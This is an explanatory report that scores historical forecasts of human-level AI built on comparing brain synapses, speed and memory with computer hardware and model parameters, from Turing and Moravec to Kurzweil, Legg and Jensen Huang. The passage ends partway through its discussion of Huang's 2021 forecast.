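# Forecasts that compared AI model parameters with brain synapses, and how they fared

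## Parameters, synapses and how a comparison becomes a forecast

Since 1950, forecasters have predicted when human-level artificial intelligence would arrive by comparing the size of machines with the size of the brain. They estimate the human brain's size in some unit, find the size of the best computers or neural networks in a matching unit, and extend the machines' growth until the two figures meet. Early versions compared memory or processing speed. The best-known recent version compares the parameters of an AI model (the numbers that training adjusts) with the synapses of the brain (the junctions between its cells). Forecasters who use it expect something important to happen at about 100 trillion parameters.

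### What a parameter is

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (its bias), and applies a fixed function to the total, often one that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A weight expresses how strongly one unit affects another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) counts both weights and biases as parameters, because a model learns both from data. In training, a program compares the network's output with the desired one, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats this many times.

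A teaching handout, *Worked Example*, uses a network small enough to count by hand. It has two inputs, two units in a middle layer and one output unit, and its task is to output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. Each of the three units has two weights and a bias, which makes nine parameters. Many sets of values would do the job, and this is one of them:

| Unit | Weight on first incoming number | Weight on second incoming number | Bias |
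|---|---|---|---|
| Middle unit A | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Middle unit B | −20 | −20 | 30 |
| Output unit | 20 | 20 | −30 |

With the inputs 1 and 0, unit A gets 20 − 10 = 10, which the squeezing function turns into almost exactly 1. Unit B gets −20 + 30 = 10 and also gives almost 1. The output unit then gets 20 + 20 − 30 = 10, so the answer is 1, which is correct. With the inputs 1 and 1, unit A still gives 1, but unit B gets −10 and gives almost 0, so the output unit gets −10 and the answer is 0. The rule is contained entirely in those nine numbers, and the same program could compute something else with other values.

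Real networks differ from this one mostly in scale. The physicist John Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units, 435 connections and fewer than 500 parameters, according to the Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), while large language models can now have more than a trillion parameters. Such gaps are easiest to state in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, with 175 billion parameters, was nearly three orders of magnitude short of 100 trillion.

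A model's size also determines how much arithmetic it needs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and an ordinary "dense" model uses each of its parameters once for every token. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures a machine's speed. One run through the tiny network, which has six weights, takes six multiplications and six additions (leaving aside the squeezing function). This ratio of two operations per weight gives the usual approximation, which *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) adopts, that running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

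Training takes more computation because the program must also trace the error back to every weight, which adds about 4 FLOP per parameter per token. Training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model, is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The European Commission (2025) offers this formula to companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act. In its example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

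In a mixture of experts, a common design, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so the arithmetic per token depends less on the model's total size. A model with a trillion parameters might use 50 billion of them for any one token. These are called its active parameters, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses their number in the training formula for such models. Anyone who compares this model with a brain has to choose between the total and active counts, and the choice changes the result twentyfold.

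### What a synapse is

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the standard account of the biology. The brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends them along a single fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon to its many endings. Most of these endings meet another neuron across a narrow gap, at a junction called a synapse. The spike can release chemical messengers into the gap, which bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and make it more or less likely to spike.

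Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that push as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with experience. *A Narrative Review of Synaptic Transmission* describes a lasting increase in strength, which rapid stimulation typically causes, and a lasting decrease, which can follow certain patterns of slow stimulation. Because the changes persist, synapses can work as memory units, as *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces* puts it.

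Parameters and synapses share the word "weight" because the researchers who built the first artificial networks meant their units to imitate neurons and their adjustable connections to imitate synapses. They also borrowed a theory of learning from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who held that connections grow stronger when neurons are active together. The comparison has a reasonable basis, since parameters and synapses are both adjustable connection strengths that hold what the system has learned. Someone counting the places where a brain and a model store their learning would probably start with these two.

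But parameters and synapses differ greatly. A parameter is a single number that normally stays fixed after training, and a dense model uses it in one multiplication for every token. A synapse acts when a spike arrives, and its strength keeps changing, on several timescales, while the brain is working. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) compares each synapse to a chemical factory with many variable features, including the number and size of the sacs that hold the messengers and the number and sensitivity of the receptors. Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones, and neurons signal to each other in ways that a synapse count leaves out, such as through chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue.

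The largest AI models also learn from far more words than people do. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that their training text contains around 10¹³ words or tokens, and that a person encounters perhaps 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

### The four links

A comparison becomes a forecast when someone joins four claims together:

1. a count for the brain, such as 100 trillion synapses;
2. an exchange rate between brain units and machine units, such as one parameter per synapse;
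3. a growth trend for the machines;
4. the claim that equal size brings equal ability.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the largest model has 1 trillion parameters and that the record grows tenfold every three years. With 100 trillion synapses at one parameter each, the gap is two orders of magnitude, and machines close it in six years. At that point they reach parity in count, which means as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The claim about ability then turns the year of parity into the year of human-level AI. In general,

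years to parity = years per tenfold growth × log₁₀ (synapses × parameters per synapse ÷ parameters today).

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Link | New assumption | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | the starting case | in 6 years |
| Count | 1,000 trillion synapses | in 9 years |
| Exchange rate | 100 parameters per synapse | in 12 years |
| Exchange rate | 1 parameter per 1,000 synapses | 3 years ago |
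| Growth trend | tenfold every 6 years | in 12 years |
| Growth trend | the record stops growing | never |
| Equal ability | ability arrives at a hundredth of parity | now |
| Equal ability | ability depends mainly on something other than size | no date follows |

Errors in the synapse count change the predicted date surprisingly little. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* notes that the number of synapses is much less certain than the number of neurons, and published figures range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. But models grow exponentially in this forecast, so a tenfold error in the synapse count shifts the predicted date only by the time models take to grow tenfold, which is three years here.

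The exchange rate between parameters and synapses can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, and it is not clear what would make it right. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only an old steel bridge to study. That person can work out a number of bricks that would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job. But the question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge has no definite answer until one says what the equivalence is for.

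Estimates of the rate accordingly fall on both sides of one parameter per synapse. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) cites work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units and hundreds of thousands of parameters to reproduce the signalling of one cortical neuron. If a neuron has some 7,000 synapses, each synapse needs between thirty and a hundred or so parameters. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argues that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. Even if a parameter stored only one bit, one parameter would then be enough for a thousand synapses. These results do not strictly contradict each other, since copying everything a neuron does is harder than storing what a brain has learned. But choosing one over the other moves the date in the example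 by about fifteen years.

A forecast also depends on whether it compares computing power or parameters. The roboticist Hans Moravec based his forecasts on the computing power that hand-written programs needed to do the work of the retina. *Parameter vs Synapse?* argues that networks that learn may need far more computing power than hand-written code for the same job. The largest models of the time had at most 10 billion parameters, which matched only the retina at one parameter per synapse, although they ran on computers more powerful than Moravec had thought necessary for human-level AI.

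An error in the assumed growth rate changes the whole remaining wait in proportion, so it shifts distant forecasts the most. The estimated rate depends heavily on which years the forecaster looks at. Growth from Hopfield's 500 parameters in 1982 to a trillion in 2024 is a little over nine orders of magnitude in 42 years, or tenfold every four and a half years. At that pace, going from 1 trillion to 100 trillion takes nine years. Someone who looked only at a short burst of growth could get an answer in months. Growth also continues only if people keep paying for it, and developers may find a better use for their money than larger models. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from model size alone.

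That finding also bears on the claim about ability, because it means that ability can rise without an increase in size. Carlsmith discusses an older weakness of the claim, which is that hardware of the right size is useless without the right software. In machine learning, that software comes from training. An image classifier he cites took about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A network with 100 trillion random parameters would have parity in count but no abilities. The claim would also fail if machines reached human performance with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

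### How to score a forecast

The date alone is a poor test of a forecast's reasoning, because errors can cancel. A forecaster who assumes too few synapses and too slow a trend may still name the right year. This report therefore scores each link separately. It checks the synapse count against later measurements, and the exchange rate between synapses and parameters against laboratory evidence and calculations of what the brain computes. The trend is right if machines reached the predicted size by the predicted date. The claim that a machine of a certain size will have a certain ability can be tested only when a machine reaches that size or shows that ability at another size. A forecast whose date has not arrived counts as open, even if one of its links has already failed.

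*Moore's Law, but on Spice*, a personal blog post from February 2021, sets out most of the reasoning. Its author multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion synapses, and assumed one parameter per synapse, calling this a big "if". The largest models seemed to be growing tenfold every three months, which would have taken them to 1,600 trillion parameters by the end of 2021. The author doubted this would happen, partly because of the electricity it would take.

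The forecast's count of 700 trillion synapses lies within the published range. It is still unsettled how many parameters correspond to one synapse. The projected growth in model size was badly wrong. Nearly five years after the forecast's target date, *Hostages* put the largest networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, more than a thousand times too small. Because no model came near 700 trillion parameters, the forecast's failure is not evidence either way about what a model of that size could do.

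## Published forecasts from computer speed and memory, 1950 to 2012

### Turing's billion bits

The mathematician Alan Turing made the earliest forecast of this kind, based on computer memory. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", now better known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage could play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

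Turing based his figure of 10⁹ bits on estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He leaned towards the low end, and thought that most of this capacity held visual impressions and only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. His figure was about half the 2 × 10⁹ bits he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A store of 10⁷ bits was already practicable in 1950. He was not worried about speed, because the parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells did.

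The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the work. (Writing every day, they would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the store.) He hoped for a quicker method, and suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

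Computers reached his memory figure on time. The Macintosh that Hans Moravec used for robot vision in 2000 had 500 megabytes (4 × 10⁹ bits) of memory (Moravec 2000, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*). Larger systems had held several billion bits by 1995.

The ability Turing had forecast came about a quarter of a century late. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes an experiment close to Turing's design, which the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen reported in 2025. Nearly 500 people took part, some undergraduates and some recruited online. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for five minutes, then judged which was human. The researchers told some of the systems to play a particular character, or "persona". Turing's condition was that interrogators be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, so a machine meets it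 by passing for the human in at least 30 per cent of games.

| System | Interrogators chose it as the human | Interrogators were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

Both newer models met Turing's condition even without a persona. His bar was rather low, since a chatbot from the 1960s came within seven points of it. Jones and Bergen use a stricter standard, that the machine's success rate must not be significantly below 50 per cent, and only the models with personas met it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such experiments show only that developers can optimise AI for a very simple version of the test, in which human judges do not perform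 well. That is a fair complaint about the test as a measure of thinking, but it doesn't change how the forecast scored, because Turing himself specified five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator.

No one has proved whether 10⁹ bits is enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at the usual 16 bits each fill about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. This is more than six thousand times what Turing allowed, and within his range for the whole brain. A much smaller program might also pass Turing's test, so the result does not show that he was wrong about memory.

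Turing's neglect of speed looks like the more serious mistake. Developers reached his goal by training models, which is closer to teaching his child machine than to employing his sixty programmers, and training takes a huge amount of arithmetic. The LLaMa model was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, so the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moravec's Macintosh, at a billion instructions per second, would have needed more than a billion years to do that much arithmetic.

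### Moravec and the retina

Moravec based his forecasts on speed because he had seen slow computers hold robots back. In the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to interpret stereo images as they arrived. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls comparing the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimating the brain's speed at about 10¹² operations per second. AI researchers were working with about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), a millionth of that speed. In 1974 he thought engineers might close the gap by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, in an Apollo-scale project that would take about ten years and a few billion dollars. In his 1978 essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still allowed ten years for the hardware and expected human equivalence "perhaps by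 the next decade". Nobody funded such a project, and machines did not reach human equivalence by that date.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that the field lacked ideas and that existing computers were already fast enough. A note in McCarthy's files, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), expresses doubt that the AI methods of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times the increase Moravec considered necessary. The amount of computation used to train modern models is strong evidence against McCarthy's view that 1970s computers were fast enough. But his doubt about methods was a good objection to any forecast that treats equal size as equal ability. Moravec had only a partial answer, which was that researchers could use the growing computer to develop the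 methods.

In the mid-1980s Moravec looked for a firmer way to convert nerve tissue into computing. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its function fairly well and had written robot vision programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the calculation in full:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one small patch of the image, signalling an edge or a movement there.
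2. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, which makes 10 million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

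The steps that concern the retina are fairly secure, although two years later Moravec allowed "a few hundred" instructions per detection. The jump to the whole brain is much weaker, because it assumes that any cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. By Moravec's own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by the number of neurons would multiply the retina's figure by 1,000 and give the brain only 10¹² instructions per second. He preferred to scale by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, but he called the step a "risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better emerged.

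Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together, without copying how the neurons do it. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec conceded that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second.

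Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions per second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would reconcile the two figures. The match adds little to the argument, however, because nobody had measured that efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power, an efficiency of one third would have fitted just as well.

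Moravec separately estimated the brain's memory. He assumed 100 trillion synapses, each with enough distinguishable states to store one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. An 8-bit parameter also occupies one byte, so he was in effect counting one parameter per synapse about two decades before forecasters applied that rule to large language models.

The two estimates matched at one megabyte per MIPS, a ratio that computers had kept since the 1940s. Moravec took this as a sign that the ratio held for nervous systems too. However, the match depended on his assumption of one byte per synapse. With a synapse count of 1,000 trillion, the top of the published range, the two estimates would have differed by a factor of ten.

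### How Moravec's dates turned out

Moravec based dated forecasts on two estimates of the brain's computing speed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he used 10¹³ (10 trillion) operations per second, and wrote that a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both came early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, and Moravec reports that the cluster ran at over 10 trillion operations per second. By 2017 Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, rated at 11 trillion FLOP/s, sold for $699.

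In 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing speed tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, and expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. He focused on home computers because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person could do.

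By the most natural measure, manufacturers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale that January at a list price of $1,999, roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, and Nvidia rated it at about 105 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Moravec had estimated that personal computers of 1999 were a million times slower than the brain. Closing that gap in 26 years took about twenty doublings, or one every 16 months. He had reported doublings every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the 1990s, so the pace he extrapolated was about right.

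This should be discounted a little, because a graphics card still needs a computer around it and performs well only when many similar calculations can run side by side. A general-purpose processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles per second, reaches only 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of what is needed. Moravec drew a similar distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else. The graphics card is probably the fairer comparison, since detecting edges across an image is the sort of work it does best. If the forecast is judged by general-purpose processors instead, it remains open until 2030.

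Memory fell far behind. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less than Moravec's 100 terabytes. At mid-2025 desktop memory prices of $3 or so per gigabyte, 100 terabytes would have cost about $300,000, and prices rose steeply in the following months. Hard disks were much cheaper, at perhaps $1,500 to $2,000 for the same capacity. But Moravec wanted a machine that could run through its whole memory in about a second, and four or five large disks reading at full speed would need more than a day. Chip speeds had risen much faster than memory prices had fallen, so the steady ratio he relied on no longer held.

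A computer that matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed can hold only a small fraction of 100 trillion parameters in its fast memory. His speed and memory estimates once implied the same date for computers to match the brain, but they now imply dates many years apart.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) also forecast what the machines would do. He expected general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010 that would clean bathrooms, assemble gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and do light mechanical work. They would need a billion operations per second, about the brain power of a reptile. Robots that learn by conditioning would follow by 2020, robots that rehearse tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that reason like people between 2030 and 2040. Moravec had the hardware for the first group on his desk in 2000. He then raised the requirement to 5,000 MIPS (five billion instructions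 per second) and still hoped for such robots by 2010, but nobody was selling one that year. The claim that equal size brings equal ability therefore failed a test at the level of a reptile.

In his 1998 essay, Moravec predicted the economics of modern AI better than he predicted robots. He pointed out that machines, unlike animals, can copy what they have learned. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times more powerful than anything that fits in a robot, and then install the results in many cheaper machines. This undercuts his reason for waiting for the $1,000 computer. If one training run can serve millions of customers, a company can afford a very expensive machine for it, and it matters much less when a home computer will match the brain.

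### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead of comparing tissues. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's. Moravec estimated how much work a program must do to replace a piece of tissue, while Kurzweil assumed that every connection calculates constantly. Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer, in 1999 dollars, would roughly equal the brain (quoted in the discussion thread *Reinvent Yourself*, 2016). In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview from the early 2000s, he said the same step was about twenty years away and acknowledged that whether the software would exist was more controversial.

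In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil halved the estimate to 10¹⁶ and expected supercomputers to reach it by the end of that decade and personal computers about ten years later. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* later listed his dates as 2020 for the $1,000 machine and 2025 for the simulation of an entire human brain.

Supercomputers reached the forecast speed only slightly late. According to the TOP500 list, the world's fastest machine in November 2010 ran at 2.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a quarter of the forecast speed. Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ a year later, and a Chinese machine passed 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013. Other forecasts of supercomputer speed from the period did equally well. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, used the same method in 1997. It put the fastest machine at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second and cited a trend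 of thousandfold growth per decade. That trend led to 1.5 × 10¹⁵ by the end of 2007, and IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008.

Cheap computers fell much further short. In 2019, a graphics card at roughly the price Kurzweil had named could do about 13 trillion FLOP/s, about 1/1,500 of his 1999 estimate for the brain. In 2020, $1,000 was more than enough for a card with 30 trillion FLOP/s, less than 1/300 of the lower 2005 estimate, 10¹⁶. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reached about a hundredth of that estimate. Nvidia also advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the card, but that speed is for operations on 4-bit numbers, assumes that the chip can skip many of them, and is still only a third of the estimate.

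Supercomputers did better partly because governments kept buying larger and more expensive ones, which does not lower the price of a home computer. Kurzweil's result also depended on his higher estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶. He and Moravec extrapolated the same falling prices, and if Moravec had started from Kurzweil's estimate, his home computer would have been about 200 times too slow in 2025. Moravec's good score on speed is therefore weak evidence that his own figure for the brain, 10¹⁴, is right. Carlsmith's central estimate of 2020, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, lies between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's.

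Most of the dates Kurzweil gave for machine abilities have yet to arrive. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records his prediction that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. By Turing's own standard, this has already happened. The forecast remains open under the harder terms of a $20,000 bet Kurzweil made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which three judges interview each contestant for two hours. AI Impacts also reconstructs his argument for a "singularity" in 2045, which requires $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. The first figure is about a thousand times what the RTX 5090 offers in 32-bit arithmetic. The second is his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, multiplied by ten billion people.

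Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has kept nearly the same forecast date for many years. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave 2028 as the mean of his distribution for human-level AI and 2025 as the single most likely year. In 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by 2028. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces his forecast to about 2000 and groups it with Moravec's and Kurzweil's as predictions based on the number of operations the brain performs each second. Legg's forecast remains open until the end of 2028.

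The AI Futures Project considers the record of all three men surprisingly good compared with what their contemporaries would probably have said. That judgement may be right, but it relies on the project's own expectation that human-level AI is fairly near, because the outcome is not yet known. The project also reports that Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In *Mind Children*, however, he predicted a supercomputer with enough power before 2010, and three years after the book he predicted human-like reasoning for the 2030s. The 2010 forecast therefore counts as a success if it is scored as a date for hardware, but as a failure if it is scored as a date for AI.

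### Simulated brains

By the late 2000s supercomputers were fast enough for a more direct approach, simulating a network with as many neurons and synapses as a brain. In 2007 the IBM executive Alfred Zollar predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2010 and so run "at the same speed as the human brain" (Modha, 2007, *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec*). The supercomputer Roadrunner reached that speed two years early, but nobody claimed that it could do what a brain does.

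The blogger Dharmendra Modha also led IBM's brain simulation work, which the US defence research agency DARPA supported through a programme called SyNAPSE. A blog post, *DARPA's 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* (2010), summarises the programme's April 2008 call for proposals. DARPA wanted an electronic system with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses that would fit into two litres and draw less than a kilowatt. The post's title calls this system an "AGI (artificial general intelligence) brain", but the post lists targets only for the hardware's size and power consumption.

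In 2009 Modha's group simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses, about the size of a cat's cortex, hundreds of times slower than real time. In 2012 they used Sequoia, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers, to simulate a network of 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, which ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The network consisted of about 2 billion identical blocks, each with 256 neurons and a grid of 65,536 synapses, and each synapse was either on or off. The group was testing a design for a new kind of chip, and said the network was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

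In a narrow sense, a machine matched the brain's synapse count in 2012, and no human-like ability appeared. This refutes the crudest claim about equal size, that 100 trillion connections of any kind would produce intelligence. But nobody had trained the network to do a task, so the run is not evidence about what a trained network with 100 trillion parameters could do. Its on-off synapses also held one bit each, an eighth of what Moravec had allowed, and together they would have fit in about 17 terabytes.

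The neuroscientist Henry Markram aimed for much more biological detail. At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said his team could build a human brain within ten years. In 2015 his group published a detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The human brain has roughly three million times as many neurons. No one had simulated a human brain by Markram's deadline of 2019 or by Kurzweil's date of 2025.

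Markram's forecast probably failed because the simulation he planned was so detailed. Simulating the chemistry and electrical behaviour of each cell takes far more computing per synapse than IBM's on-off switches did, and it also requires measurements of the brain that nobody had made. Among the hardware-only forecasts in this table, those about supercomputer speed did best.

| Forecast | Brain estimate | Due | Result |
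|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: a computer with 10⁹ bits | 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits | about 2000 | Met by 1995 |
| Turing, 1950: success in the imitation game | 10⁹ bits enough for the game | about 2000 | About 25 years late, with a far larger memory |
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence | a million times the computers of the day | about 1988 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988: $10 million supercomputer | 10¹³ operations per second | before 2010 | Met in 2004 |
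| Moravec, 1988: $1,000 computer | 10¹³ operations per second | 2030 | Met by 2017, on a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1991: general-purpose robots | 10⁹ operations per second, for a reptile | 2000 to 2010 | Hardware arrived, ability did not |
| Moravec, 1998: speed of a $1,000 computer | 10¹⁴ instructions per second | before 2030 | Roughly met in 2025, on a graphics card |
| Moravec, 1998: memory to match | 10¹⁴ bytes | before 2030 | Open; about 3,000 times short in 2025 |
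| Kurzweil, 1999: $1,000 computer | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2019 | Missed, about 1,500 times short |
| Kurzweil, 2005: supercomputer | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Met in 2011 |
| Kurzweil, 2005: $1,000 computer | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | about 2020 | Missed, over 300 times short |
| Kurzweil, 2005: Turing test | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2029 | Met by Turing's standard; open by the terms of his bet |
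| Zollar, 2007: supercomputer at brain speed | 10¹⁵ calculations per second | 2010 | Speed met in 2008 |
| Markram, 2009: simulated human brain | the whole brain in biological detail | 2019 | Missed |
| Legg, 2011: human-level AI | operations per second | about 2028 | Open |

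## Published forecasts from neural network size, 2016 to 2023

From about 2016, forecasters could extrapolate the size of trained neural networks as well as the speed and memory of computers. Unlike IBM's 2012 simulation, these networks could do something useful, so it made more sense to compare their size with a brain's. An early forecast was based on the number of neurons, but later forecasters counted connections instead and so expected parity with the brain more than thirty years sooner.

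### Neurons by the 2050s

The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, plots twenty artificial networks by number of units, from the perceptron of 1958 to Google's GoogLeNet of 2014. Networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years since the introduction of hidden units (those between input and output). At that pace, the authors wrote, artificial networks would not have as many neurons as the human brain "until at least the 2050s". On their chart, the trend reaches the human number in 2056. They added that new technologies might speed up this growth, but that a biological neuron may do more than an artificial one, which would widen the real gap.

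Network size has so far stayed a little ahead of the forecast trend. Counting back from 100 billion neurons in 2056 gives 3 to 4 million units for mid-2020. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, had about 4.7 million, with 49,152 hidden units in each of its 96 layers. The trend gives 15 million for July 2025, and Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had about 47 million, which is roughly four years ahead. The forecast remains open.

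Forecasts based on connections predicted much earlier dates than those based on units, because connections grow faster. Doubling the width of every layer doubles the units but quadruples the connections between them. GPT-3 had about 37,000 parameters per hidden unit, whereas the brain has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. The brain therefore has about 20,000 times as many neurons as GPT-3 had hidden units, but only about 700 times as many synapses as GPT-3 had parameters, assuming the brain has 125 trillion synapses.

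### Huang's 100 trillion parameters by 2023

At chip maker Nvidia's conference in April 2021, chief executive Jensen Huang predicted "100 trillion plus parameter models by 2023". He said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, and he expected models with several trillion parameters within a year. For scale, he said the brain has about 125 trillion synapses, though he called the comparison "very loose" (Rev, *NVIDIA GTC 2021 Keynote Event with CEO Jensen Huang Transcript April 12*, 2021).

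His arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was the largest model he mentioned, so the gap was

125 trillion ÷ 175 billion ≈ 714, which is about 9.5 doublings,

9.5 doublings × 2.5 months ≈ 24 months.

This gives parity in May 2022 if counted from GPT-3's release, or April 2023 if counted from the day of the talk. The later date fits the year he named.

The growth rate came from only 27 months of data. NVIDIA's slide for this part of the talk plots seven language models from 2018 to 2020, from ELMo, with 94 million parameters, to GPT-3. Size grew about 1,900-fold between those two, doubling every two and a half months. Huang also compared GPT-3 with Google's first transformer, which had 65 million parameters three years earlier. That comparison gives a doubling every 3.1 months and puts parity only half a year later.

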